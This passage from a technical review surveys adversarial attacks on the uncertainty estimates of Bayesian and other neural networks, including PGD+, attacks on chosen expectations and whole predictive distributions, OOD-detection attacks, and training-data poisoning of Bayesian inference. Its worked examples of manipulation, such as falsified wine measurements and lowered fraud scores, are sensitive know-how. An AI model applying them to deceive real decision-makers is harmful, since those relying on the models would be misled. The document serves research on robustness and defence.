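Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked two networks with Monte Carlo dropout, the only approximately Bayesian models in the study. They used either the predictive entropy or the variance between passes to rank predictions. The attacker targeted that score directly or ignored it and targeted the softmax confidence of the network with dropout switched off. These are the AURCs at a budget of 0.005:

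| Network | Ranking by | No attack | Attack on the score | Attack on softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 30 passes | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance, 10 passes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 30 passes | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | Variance, 10 passes | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The variance measures epistemic uncertainty, but it offered no protection. The attack on softmax did more damage in every row of the results table, although it did not use dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary.

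A single-step attack also doesn't reliably show which score is harder to manipulate. Raising the budget tenfold, to 0.05, reduced the damage to MobileNetV2's variance ranking from 0.62 to 0.44, probably because the longer step overshot, as FGSM steps can. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an iterative version of the attack, like PGD, might avoid this.

Averaging several networks helped mainly against very small perturbations. At a budget of 0.0005, an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which is not a posterior sample, had an AURC of 0.155, compared with 0.269 for a single network. At 0.005, the ensemble had an AURC of 0.523 and the single network 0.555.

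### PGD+

ACE preserves accuracy so that the attack goes unnoticed. Feng and colleagues wanted an attacker who does both kinds of damage at once, with wrong labels that also look certain. Their attack, PGD+, has two stages:

1. Take the BNN's own prediction for the clean image as the label. For 40 steps, raise the loss of the averaged prediction for that label.
2. Starting from the result, take another 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy.

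Each step uses ten posterior draws. Both stages project the perturbed image back to within the maximum allowed distance of the original, so PGD+ takes more steps than ordinary PGD but can't make a larger change.

An attacker who uses the model's own prediction doesn't need the true label, which ACE requires. The BNNs' predictions match the true labels on more than 99% of clean MNIST images.

The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy strengthens whichever class is already most probable. Suppose the first stage cuts the true class's probability to 0.01 and leaves three wrong classes with 0.33 each. The predicted label is wrong, but the entropy is 1.14, so the model might abstain. If the second stage then moves almost all the probability to one wrong class, giving 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17.

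If the first stage fails to change the label, the second raises the model's confidence in the correct label, which helps the defender. Feng and colleagues still found PGD+ stronger than both an 80-step attack on accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

### The detection test

For their own detection test, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They had the model reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, and recorded its accuracy on the rest each time. The average selective accuracy (ASA) is the mean of these accuracies.

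Suppose that the model labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, and that its accuracy is 50% before it rejects anything. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy rises to 100% once half of the images have been rejected and stays there. Feng and colleagues treat the rise as a straight line, which averages 75%, so the ASA over both halves is 87.5%. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first. Accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, averaging 25%, and then stays at zero, for an ASA of 12.5%. Rejecting images at random gives an ASA of 50%.

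The straight line is an approximation. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% the line gives. On the actual curve, the best and worst possible scores are about 84.7% and 15.3%. The difference is small, but it means that a score near 15% is already a complete failure.

These are the results for the convolutional BNNs, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST:

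| Model | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | MNIST PGD+ | Fashion PGD | Fashion PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| Variational inference on weights | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% | 30.94% | 24.17% |

The results in the FGSM column help explain the optimism of 2017. Uncertainty did not fall below its level on clean images, and accuracy rose as the model rejected more images. But part of the high score comes from attacked images that the model still classified correctly (42% of them for function-space inference), so the score overstates how well the detector worked.

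Ordinary PGD on the averaged prediction misled the detector even though the attack never used the entropy. On MNIST, three of the four models scored far below 50%, the score expected from random rejection. Their wrong predictions had lower uncertainty than their correct ones, so rejecting uncertain inputs made the models less accurate.

The effect of the second stage depended heavily on the model. For function-space inference, it cut the score from 38.79% to 17.52%, close to the floor. This model ranked above dropout under PGD alone but below it under PGD+. For dropout, the second stage did no further damage, and the score rose by about three points. Dropout's errors under PGD were probably already so confident that little entropy was left to remove.

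HMC on MNIST scored 60% even under PGD+, so Feng and colleagues go too far in describing all the methods as failing and coming close to the minimum. PGD had cut HMC's accuracy to 0.57%, so the few attacked images it still classified correctly can't explain that score. Its uncertainty must still have separated some attacked images from clean ones. Its mistakes were also less confident. The predictions it kept under PGD+ had an average negative log-likelihood of 4.45, compared with 10.03 to 10.84 for the other three models.

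A more accurate posterior may be responsible, but the experiment can't establish this. Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 images to save memory, and less data leaves a wider posterior with more disagreement among its draws. Ten draws per step may also have given the attacker too noisy a gradient for this model. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC did fall below 50%.

On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a budget of 8/255, the three approximate methods scored between 19.8% and 22.9% under PGD and around 20% under PGD+, so the extra stage made little difference there. The detection results don't include an ordinary network, so they can't show whether a BNN's entropy is better or worse at signalling an attack than an ordinary network's.

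### Unfamiliar images under attack

The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used the same scale, but half of the images came from the same dataset as the model's training data and half came from a different one. The OOD images were Fashion-MNIST clothing for MNIST, MNIST digits for Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10. Any label for an OOD image counts as an error, so the model should reject these images first.

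Feng and colleagues attacked only the foreign images, using PGD to lower the entropy. One stage is enough here, because every confident answer is wrong. The ASA changed as follows:

| Model | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.92% | 47.16% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88% | 20.01% | 77.51% | 15.31% |
| Variational inference on weights | 83.92% | 18.03% | 79.16% | 15.33% |
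| Function-space variational inference | 84.10% | 15.45% | 80.54% | 15.24% |

Without an attack, the models on MNIST scored close to the maximum of 84.7%. Under PGD, the scores for function-space inference on MNIST and all three models on CIFAR-10 fell to the minimum of about 15.3%, which means the models were more certain about nearly every out-of-distribution image than about nearly every in-distribution one. FGSM lowered the scores on CIFAR-10 by only two to six points, so an evaluator who relied on it would have thought the attack had barely affected the detectors.

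Feng and colleagues say that the attack makes the models reject familiar images. This happens because the test rejects a fixed share of the images, starting with the most uncertain. The attack changes neither the familiar images nor the model's uncertainty about them. A system with a fixed entropy threshold would accept the same familiar images as before, but it would now accept the foreign images too. Making it reject familiar images would require a separate attack that raises their entropy, which this experiment did not include.

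### Similar failures without a posterior

Recent studies of other kinds of model found the same weaknesses, though they can't show anything about disagreement between posterior draws.

Label attacks mostly lowered the entropy of CLIP, which is not Bayesian. It has one set of weights, and its entropy comes from a single vector of class probabilities. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, the attacks cut its average accuracy from 64% to about 4% under CW and 0.5% under AutoAttack. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore have become less sensitive as errors increased.

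Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as accounts linked by payments, are also vulnerable. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on non-Bayesian graph neural networks that adds or removes links to the target node. Like ACE, the attack keeps the predicted label and changes the confidence. A fraudster might lower an account's fraud score from 99% to 60%, so that the system still labels it fraudulent but a person has to check it.

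An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't take small gradient steps. The method uses the gradient to estimate which edge would change the confidence most, gives less weight to edges likely to change the label, and keeps several candidate graphs at once. If the label changes, the objective switches to restoring it. To make the model underconfident, the attack minimises the divergence between the class probabilities and an even split. For $C$ classes this divergence is $\log C - H(p)$, so minimising it maximises the entropy.

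In one comparison, the attack lowered the confidence of all 100 nodes, by 0.364 on average. Random changes to the links lowered it by 0.237, so much of the fragility does not depend on optimising the changes.

Dang and colleagues measured the overall damage with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, a model calibrated by rescaling its logits had an error of 0.055. The attack raised it to 0.062 by making the model overconfident and to 0.135 by making it underconfident. With the most resistant calibration method, which reweights the edges, the error reached only 0.065 in the underconfident case.

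They also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This holds for underconfidence, because if an attacker could push every confidence down to $1/C$ without changing a label, the calibration error would be the accuracy minus $1/C$, which grows with accuracy. Their formula for overconfidence also grows with accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of calibration error. For two classes and perfect accuracy, it gives an error of 0.5, although a model that is always certain and always right is perfectly calibrated. Under the usual definition, full confidence in every answer produces an error of 1 minus the accuracy. With three classes and 85% accuracy, the worst overconfidence attack would cause an error of 0.15, and the worst underconfidence attack an error of 0.52.

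## Attacks on chosen expectations and on the whole predictive distribution

ACE and PGD+ have fixed goals. ACE scrambles a model's confidence ranking, and PGD+, the two-stage attack by Feng and colleagues, produces wrong labels with low entropy. An attacker may want a more specific result, such as a valuation of exactly 3 or a forecast with four times its usual variance. Arce and colleagues propose two attacks for this. Their point attack moves the expectation of a chosen function towards a target number, and their distribution attack moves the whole PPD towards a target distribution. Both use posterior samples, so the attacker doesn't need a formula for the posterior.

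### Choosing what to move

Let $g(x, y)$ be any function of the input and the outcome. The attacker picks a target $G^*$ and solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|_2^2, \qquad \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',D}\big[g(x', y)\big].$$

The choice of $g$ determines what the attack moves:

| $g(x,y)$ | Its expectation $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| The outcome $y$, in regression | Predictive mean |
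| A vector with 1 for the class that occurs and 0 elsewhere | Averaged class probabilities |
| The payoff of a decision | Expected utility |
| 1 if $y$ falls below a limit, otherwise 0 | Probability of falling below the limit |
| The pair $(y, y^2)$ | Predictive mean and second moment, which together fix the variance |

The buyer in the earlier regression example receives $y$ and pays a penalty of 15 if $y$ falls below −1. The attacker uses that payoff as $g$, with a target of −0.5, to look for an input at which the buyer would refuse the contract.

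Arce and colleagues also list quantiles and entropies as possible targets, but neither is the expectation of a fixed function. For a quantile, the attacker would have to target the probability that $y$ falls below a limit instead. The entropy is the expectation of $-\log p(y \mid x', D)$, which depends on the PPD itself, and the attacker can only estimate the PPD.

The standard attack on a label is another special case. Let $g$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a target of 0. Then $\mu$ is the averaged probability of the true class, $\bar p$, and $J = \bar p^2$. The gradient of $J$ is $2\bar p\,\nabla \bar p$, while the loss of the averaged prediction, $-\log \bar p$, has the gradient $-\nabla\bar p/\bar p$. Lowering $J$ and raising the loss both require moving against $\nabla\bar p$, so FGSM takes the same step for either objective. FGSM and PGD can follow the gradient of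 any $J$, so attacking the predictive mean is one choice of $g$ among many.

In regression, untargeted PGD pushes the predictive mean as far as it can from the true value. The point attack pulls the mean towards a chosen number, and moving it past that number doesn't improve the attack's objective. The point attack also doesn't need the true value.

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, had already attacked chosen expectations in forecasting. Their models predict a sequence of future values, such as stock prices, by sampling one value at a time and feeding it back in. The attacker can choose any statistic of that sequence and move its expectation towards a target. These networks have a single set of weights, so the randomness comes from sampling the future values rather than from a posterior over weights. As with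 Bayesian models, though, the attacker needs the gradient of an expectation that they can only estimate by sampling.

### A product of two expectations

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^\top \nabla \mu(x').$$

The factor $\mu - G^*$ is the remaining distance to the target, and $\nabla\mu$ describes how the expectation responds to the input. Changing the input can alter $g$ directly and can also alter how probable each outcome is. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, both effects fit into one expectation:

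$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',w}\Big[\nabla g(x', y) + g(x', y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x', w)\Big].$$

The attacker can estimate $\mu$ and $\nabla\mu$ by averaging over samples, but must use separate samples for each. Estimates from the same samples are usually correlated, in which case the expected value of their product differs from the product of their expected values.

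Suppose there is one feature $x$, every posterior draw predicts a Gaussian $y$ with mean $x$ and variance 1, and the attacker wants to move the mean from 2 to 3. The true gradient of $J$ is $2(2-3)(1) = -2$, so a step against it correctly raises $x$. If the attacker estimates both factors from the same single sample, the product averages +2, and the step goes the wrong way. With ten shared samples, the average is −1.6, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. With separate samples for each factor, the average is −2 for any number of samples.

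The point attack runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input.
2. Sample $N$ posterior draws and one outcome $y$ from each, and average $g$ to estimate $\mu$.
3. Sample $M$ new pairs of draws and outcomes, and use them to estimate $\nabla\mu$.
4. Combine the two estimates into an estimate of $\nabla J$.
5. Move the input against this gradient, by a learning rate times its length.
6. Project the input back onto the budget, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

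This is projected gradient descent on $J$ with a noisy gradient. Unlike the usual L-infinity version of PGD, it uses the size of the gradient as well as its signs. A very confident network has tiny gradients, so the attack would hardly move the input unless the attacker raised the learning rate.

The formula's estimates can vary widely between samples. In the Gaussian example, it estimates the slope of the mean as $y(y-x)$, which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 2.4 at $x = 2$. The attacker can avoid this variation with the reparameterisation trick, which writes the outcome as $y = x + e$, where the noise $e$ doesn't depend on the input, and differentiates each sampled outcome. The slope is then exactly 1 for every sample. Arce and colleagues recommend the trick where the model allows it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared the two estimators on stock trading and electricity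 consumption, and reparameterisation produced the better attacks.

### Choosing the whole distribution

For the distribution attack, the attacker writes down a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the PPD:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x', D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\big[\log \pi_A(y) - \log p(y \mid x', D)\big].$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Since $\log \pi_A(y)$ doesn't depend on the input, the attacker can sample outcomes from the target distribution and search for an input at which the model gives them high probability.

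If the target puts all its probability on one label, the objective becomes $-\log$ of the averaged probability of that label. A targeted PGD attack on the averaged prediction minimises this same objective, so it is also a distribution attack.

When the PPD and the target are both Gaussian, with means $m$ and $m_A$ and variances $v$ and $v_A$, the divergence has a simple form:

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{v}{v_A} + \frac{v_A + (m_A - m)^2}{2v} - \tfrac12 .$$

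In the earlier two-feature regression, the PPD at $(1, 1)$ has mean 1 and variance 1.5. Suppose the attacker wants the same mean but a variance of 6. The divergence starts at 0.81. A unit step along $(2, 1)$ raises the variance without changing the mean and reduces the divergence to 0.29. A unit step directly away from the origin raises the variance slightly more, but it also shifts the mean by 0.7, so the divergence only falls to 0.38. A unit step along $(-1, 2)$, the direction that raises the mean fastest, increases the divergence to 1.73. The attacker doesn't need to choose weights for the mean and the variance, because the target distribution determines how changes in one trade off against changes in the other.

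### Why the sampled gradient is biased

The gradient of the distribution attack contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\big[\nabla p(y\mid x', w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\big[p(y\mid x', w)\big]}\right].$$

Sampling gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but not of their ratio. Using separate samples removed the bias for a product, but it doesn't for a ratio, because one divided by an average of samples is a biased estimate of one divided by the true average.

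Take a posterior with two equally probable networks, which give the target outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. As some feature rises, these probabilities change with slopes of 0.3 and −0.1. The average slope is 0.1 and the average probability is 0.5, so the exact ratio is 0.2, and raising the feature helps the attacker. An attacker who estimates the ratio from a few random draws gets these values on average:

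| Posterior draws | Average estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.333 |
| 2 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.167 |
| Exact | 0.200 |

With one or two draws, the estimate points the wrong way on average. Averaging repeated estimates wouldn't help, because each has the same bias. The same effect made an attack with few draws drift towards the average loss.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a method from Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, which concerns how to design experiments that yield the most information. MLMC stands for multilevel Monte Carlo. The idea is to write the exact value as the one-draw estimate plus a series of corrections, one for each doubling of the number of draws:

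$$0.2 = -0.333 + 0.267 + 0.171 + 0.063 + \dots$$

The sum has infinitely many corrections, so it can't be computed term by term. Instead, one can pick a single term at random, estimate it, and divide the estimate by the probability of picking that term. For example, the estimate of a term with a 3% chance of being picked is multiplied by about 33. The result equals the whole sum on average, which removes the bias.

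This works only if the corrections shrink quickly enough, since each level needs twice as many draws as the one before. Goda and colleagues achieve this by reusing draws. To estimate the correction from four draws to eight, they compute the ratio from all eight draws and subtract the average of the ratios from the two halves. Because the halves share their draws with the full set, most of the random error cancels. Under some conditions on the model, they prove that the mean square of the corrections falls by more than half per level, which keeps both the variance and the expected computation finite. In their test problem, the mean square fell by a factor of about three per level.

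They also show that a biased gradient can mislead a search. The best design in the test problem was at about 1.05, but the one-draw gradient is the gradient of a different function that keeps increasing, so a search using it would never converge to that design.

The method can need few draws. If the probability of picking level $\ell$ is proportional to $2^{-1.5\ell}$ and the lowest level uses one draw, then 65% of the estimates use only that draw, and the average is 2.2 draws per estimate. However, the estimates are noisy because the rarely picked levels have large multipliers.

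Arce and colleagues tested both gradient estimators on a linear regression with a known exact gradient and found no sign of bias. They don't report how well the distribution attack works with the plain ratio and, for example, a hundred draws. Goda and colleagues show that the plain ratio's bias is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so it might work nearly as well.

### One step against many

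The baseline in all the experiments is a single-step attack modelled on FGSM. It estimates the gradient of the attacker's objective once, with the same sampling methods, and moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the objective.

The simplest test is the simulated regression with 1,000 observations and true coefficients of −1 and 2. The attacker wants to move the predictive mean at one input from −0.5 to 3. Under an L2 budget, the exact solution is to move the input along $\mu_n$, the posterior mean of the coefficients, until the prediction reaches the target or the budget runs out. The point attack matched this solution closely at every budget up to 0.5, and the single-step attack did about as well up to 0.3.

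This is expected for a linear model, where one gradient evaluation is enough. According to Arce and colleagues, the mean reaches the target at a distance of about 0.3. Beyond that distance, the single step has a different disadvantage, because it always moves by the full $\epsilon$ and can't stop at the target.

The reported distances don't seem to fit the stated model, though. A step of L2 length $\epsilon$ can change the mean by at most $\epsilon\|\mu_n\|_2$, and $\|\mu_n\|_2$ should be about 2.24. Moving the mean by 3.5 would then take a distance of at least 1.57, not the reported 0.3. The comparison between the attacks may still be right, but the budgets are doubtful.

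The baseline may also have had an unfair advantage. Moving each of $k$ features by $\epsilon$ changes the input by an L2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$, which is 1.4 times the budget for two features and 3.3 times for eleven. Arce and colleagues don't mention shortening the step to fit the budget.

### Wine, buildings and houses

They then attacked linear regressions on three public datasets: 4,898 white wines with quality scores, 768 buildings with their heating loads, and 20,640 records of Californian house prices. The point attack aimed for twice the average response in the training data. The distribution attack aimed for a Gaussian with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original PPD. The table shows how far the predictions remained from these targets at three L2 budgets:

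| Data | Error to target mean: 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | KL to target: 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Houses | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The house-price model was the easiest to steer. With an attack budget of 0.2, the error between its predictions and the attacker's target fell from 2.27 to 0.36, and with a budget of 0.5 it fell almost to zero. The error against the true prices rose from 0.80 to 2.31 at the smaller budget but only to 2.37 at the larger one, because the predictions were already close to the attacker's target.

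Arce and colleagues read the falling KL divergences as evidence that the attack can manipulate uncertainty. The house-price figures suggest otherwise. Suppose an attack matches the target mean perfectly and doesn't change the variance at all. The Gaussian formula, with $v_A = 4v$, then gives a divergence of

$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac14 + 2 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.81 .$$

The attack ended at 0.82 and 0.89. It seems to have moved the mean and barely changed the variance, which fits the earlier argument that an attacker can hardly change the variance of a linear model with constant noise and plenty of data. The results on the other two datasets don't show whether the attack changed the variance, because their divergences are still so high that a change in the mean alone could explain the whole fall.

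### A winery that misreports its wine

The next experiment uses a BNN and an expected utility. A winery knows the true measurements $x$ of a wine but may report slightly different ones to a rating agency. The agency's BNN predicts the quality $y$, and the value of a bottle is

$$g(x, y) = e^{y^2/100} - c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the production cost. With honest measurements the expected value is about 1.4, and the winery wants the agency to arrive at 3. The BNN has one hidden layer of three neurons, and its posterior draws come from NUTS, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

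The point attack reached the target with an L2 budget of 0.5. The single-step attack needed a larger budget and gave less stable results. Here the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so computing it once is no longer enough.

An agency might well notice the attack. Even with no production cost, a value of 3 requires a quality of about 10.5, and scores in the data range only from 3 to 8. The altered measurements may also look odd. In one published example with a budget of 0.3, the attack lowers a feature that starts at 0.006 by 0.133, which makes it negative. The other values suggest that the features run from 0 to 1, in which case a range check would reject this wine. PGD on images avoids this problem by clipping every pixel to its valid range. The framework allows such limits, but the experiments constrain only the size of the change.

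The norm affects how many measurements the winery has to falsify. The L2 attack in that example changes all eleven. An attack with the same budget in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) alters six, and two of those account for most of the change. Arce and colleagues suggest that a defender could use this to decide which measurements to protect.

The distribution attack on the same model aimed for twice the mean and four times the variance. With a budget of 0.7, it shifted the mean substantially and visibly widened the PPD. The predicted chance that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly zero to more than 0.9. So the variance of this small BNN responded to the attack, unlike that of the house-price model.

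### Digits that look foreign and letters that look familiar

Feng and colleagues attacked OOD detection only by lowering the entropy of foreign images, whereas Arce and colleagues attacked in-distribution images too. They trained a BNN on MNIST by variational inference and used notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J, as the foreign data. Without an attack, the digits mostly have low predictive entropy and the letters have higher entropy. The attacker tries to raise the entropy of the digits and lower that of the letters.

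The point attack doesn't use the entropy itself. To raise it, the attacker takes the averaged class probabilities as $\mu$ and an even split between the ten classes as the target. The objective is then

$$\sum_c \bar p_c^2 - \tfrac{1}{10},$$

which is smallest when the entropy is highest. The distribution attack uses an even split as the target distribution for digits and a single certain class for letters.

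At an L2 budget of 0.5, raising the digits' entropy was enough to make the model nearly useless for OOD detection. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but at the same budget it also nearly erased the difference between the two groups. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this budget allows an average change of about 0.018 per pixel, far below the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3.

For any BNN, raising the predictive entropy is plausibly easier than lowering it, because an attacker has more ways to do it. The averaged probabilities have low entropy only if nearly all posterior draws assign high probability to the same class. They have high entropy if each draw spreads its probability across classes or if the draws favor different classes.

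Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept only the images with the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on those. Before the attack, the images they kept were mostly digits and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy was much lower no matter how many images they kept.

The two attacks did about equally well on letters, but the distribution attack raised the entropy of digits more. Their gradients may explain the difference. Suppose a model with two classes gives the leading class a probability of 0.999. The slope of the point attack's objective with respect to the leading logit is only 0.002, because the probabilities barely change with the input. The slope of the KL divergence from an even split is 0.499, because the logarithm of the small probability still changes. The point attack therefore has little gradient to follow on the digits that the model classifies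 most confidently.

Both attacks use only the averaged probabilities, so neither can target disagreement between the draws. PGD on the predictive entropy has the same limitation.

### Attackers who know less

The wine experiments also tested attackers without full knowledge of the agency's model. Each attacker computed the altered measurements on a substitute model, and Arce and colleagues then fed them to the real one. These are the remaining errors of the point attack, with a target value of 3 and a budget of 0.5:

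| What the attacker lacks | Error to target |
|---|---|
| The network's architecture | Close to zero |
| The four least predictive features | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most predictive features | 1.36 |

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture does almost as well as one who does. Arce and colleagues call the attack with the seven worst features "reasonably effective", which seems generous. The prediction for the unaltered wine was already only about 1.6 from the target, and the attack closed roughly a sixth of that gap.

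For the distribution attack, only the attacker with the worst features did much worse than the white-box attacker, which has full knowledge. At small budgets, the attacker with the seven best features did better than the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have made the same changes, so its search must have missed them, and its results understate what a fully informed attacker could do.

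In the simulated regression, the attacker had a different sample from the same population and a different prior. Attacks on the mean still worked at small budgets, but attempts to raise the variance failed at every budget. The wine target included a doubled mean, so much of the success there may again come from moving the mean. There is little evidence that an attacker can control the spread of a model's predictions without knowing its posterior.

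An attacker who is unsure which model the defender uses can list several candidates and give each a probability. The attack then targets the PPD averaged over all of them. This adds one step to the sampling, because the attacker must draw a model before drawing its weights.

### Small networks and the cost of sampling

All of these networks are tiny. The wine model has three hidden neurons, and the digit classifier has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The convolutional BNNs that Feng and colleagues attacked are far larger, so the same budgets may not work on them. Arce and colleagues also attacked a deep ensemble with little adaptation, by treating its members as posterior draws.

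Computing time depends mostly on the number of posterior samples. The point attack uses $N + M$ samples in every iteration. The distribution attack uses a random number, whose average depends on how quickly the probabilities of the higher levels fall. The average is 2.2 draws per estimate when the probabilities are proportional to $2^{-1.5\ell}$, and about 8 when they are proportional to $2^{-1.1\ell}$. If each draw requires new Markov chain Monte Carlo steps, the draws quickly add up to a long computing time.

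The experiments also compare against only a single-step baseline, so they can't show whether the debiased gradients do better than ordinary PGD with the same objective, ten draws per step and the usual sign. They don't include PGD+ or ACE either. They do show that gradient methods can optimize these objectives, at least on small models.

### Steering the posterior through its training data

The attacks so far change an input and leave the posterior unchanged, but an attacker with access to the training data can change the posterior itself. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, delete or copy a few genuine records to move the posterior towards a chosen target distribution. In data from a Mexican trial of small business loans, 20 changes among 16,560 records moved the estimated effect on profit from −4.71 to 6.28, with a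 95% interval just above zero, which would reverse the policy conclusion. That method needs a target for every parameter, whereas the method in Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, lets the attacker target just a few posterior averages, much as the point attack does for predictions. Deleting 20 of 152 soil samples cut the estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc levels from 0.42 to 0.05. The attacker can also target a decision directly, because the best action depends on the posterior only through expected utilities. In a survey of radon in 919 Minnesota homes, the expected health cost for a new home was 2,188 under the model, so paying 2,000 to reduce the radon was worthwhile. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, lowered the expected cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

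## Defences and testing practice when uncertainty is also attacked

A defence that looks good under one attack can look worse than no defence under another. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (October 2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, who also devised the point and distribution attacks, show this for BNNs by testing several defences against attacks on labels and on uncertainty.

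### One set of models, several verdicts

The BNNs are small convolutional networks trained on MNIST by variational inference, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 2. The entropy attack is PGD aimed at raising the predictive entropy. The paper's version of PGD+ takes 25 steps against the label and then 25 steps that also raise the entropy, whereas the second stage of the original PGD+ lowers it. These are the accuracies:

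| Training | No attack | One step | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% | 89% |
| Half one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% | 79% |
| Half one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| Random mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| Clean images, then purification | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% | 88% |

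And these are the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better:

| Training | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.12 | 16.33 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Half one-step attacks | 2.82 | 14.90 | 5.54 | 3.24 |
| Half one-step attacks with noise | 0.37 | 3.56 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| Random mixture of attacks | 0.22 | 2.88 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Clean images, then purification | 3.46 | 4.10 | 3.68 | 3.38 |

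The negative log-likelihood is easier to read as a probability. The value $e^{-\text{score}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the true digits. For the undefended model, this is 0.89 on clean images, 0.66 under the entropy attack and about one in 12 million under PGD.

Accuracy barely changes under the entropy attack because the true digit can lose most of its probability and remain the most probable class. Suppose its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.45 and the other nine digits share the rest equally. The predicted label is still correct, but the example's contribution to the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.05 to 0.80.

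Training on one-step attacks raises accuracy under PGD from 6% to 14%, but under the entropy attack the trained model has lower accuracy and worse log-likelihood than the undefended one. Most of this gap comes from the training's effect on clean predictions, although the paper suggests that the entropy attack exploits the trained model's poor calibration. Before the attack, the trained model already had only 87% accuracy and a log-likelihood score of 2.82. The attack lowered its accuracy by 8 points and worsened its log-likelihood by 0.42, compared with 7 points and 0.29 for the undefended model.

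PGD+ is much weaker than PGD here when measured only by accuracy, probably because its second stage undoes the first. If PGD has pushed the probability of a wrong digit to 0.98 and that of the true digit to 0.02, raising the entropy moves probability back towards the true digit, which can become the most probable again.

In regression there is no label to restore, and PGD+ did the most damage. On the wine data, it raised the undefended model's root mean squared error to 22.47, compared with 15.19 under PGD. PGD had the same budget, so it missed far more harmful perturbations. PGD also did no better than a single step (15.32), which suggests its search was weak.

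The ranking of defences also changes with the attack. On the building heating-load data, the random mixture has a lower error than purification under PGD (2.93 against 3.19) but a higher error under PGD+ (4.69 against 3.17).

### Why random attacks make better training data

The paper's "adversarial training" baseline trains on one-step attacks, whereas standard adversarial training uses PGD. The baseline's accuracy falls from 44% under a one-step attack to 14% under a 50-step attack, which is typical of single-step training, so the baseline is not a fair measure of the standard method.

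Adding Gaussian noise to the same one-step attacks raises accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, likely because the noise moves the point where each attack lands, so the network has to learn to classify inputs correctly throughout a neighbourhood rather than only at that point.

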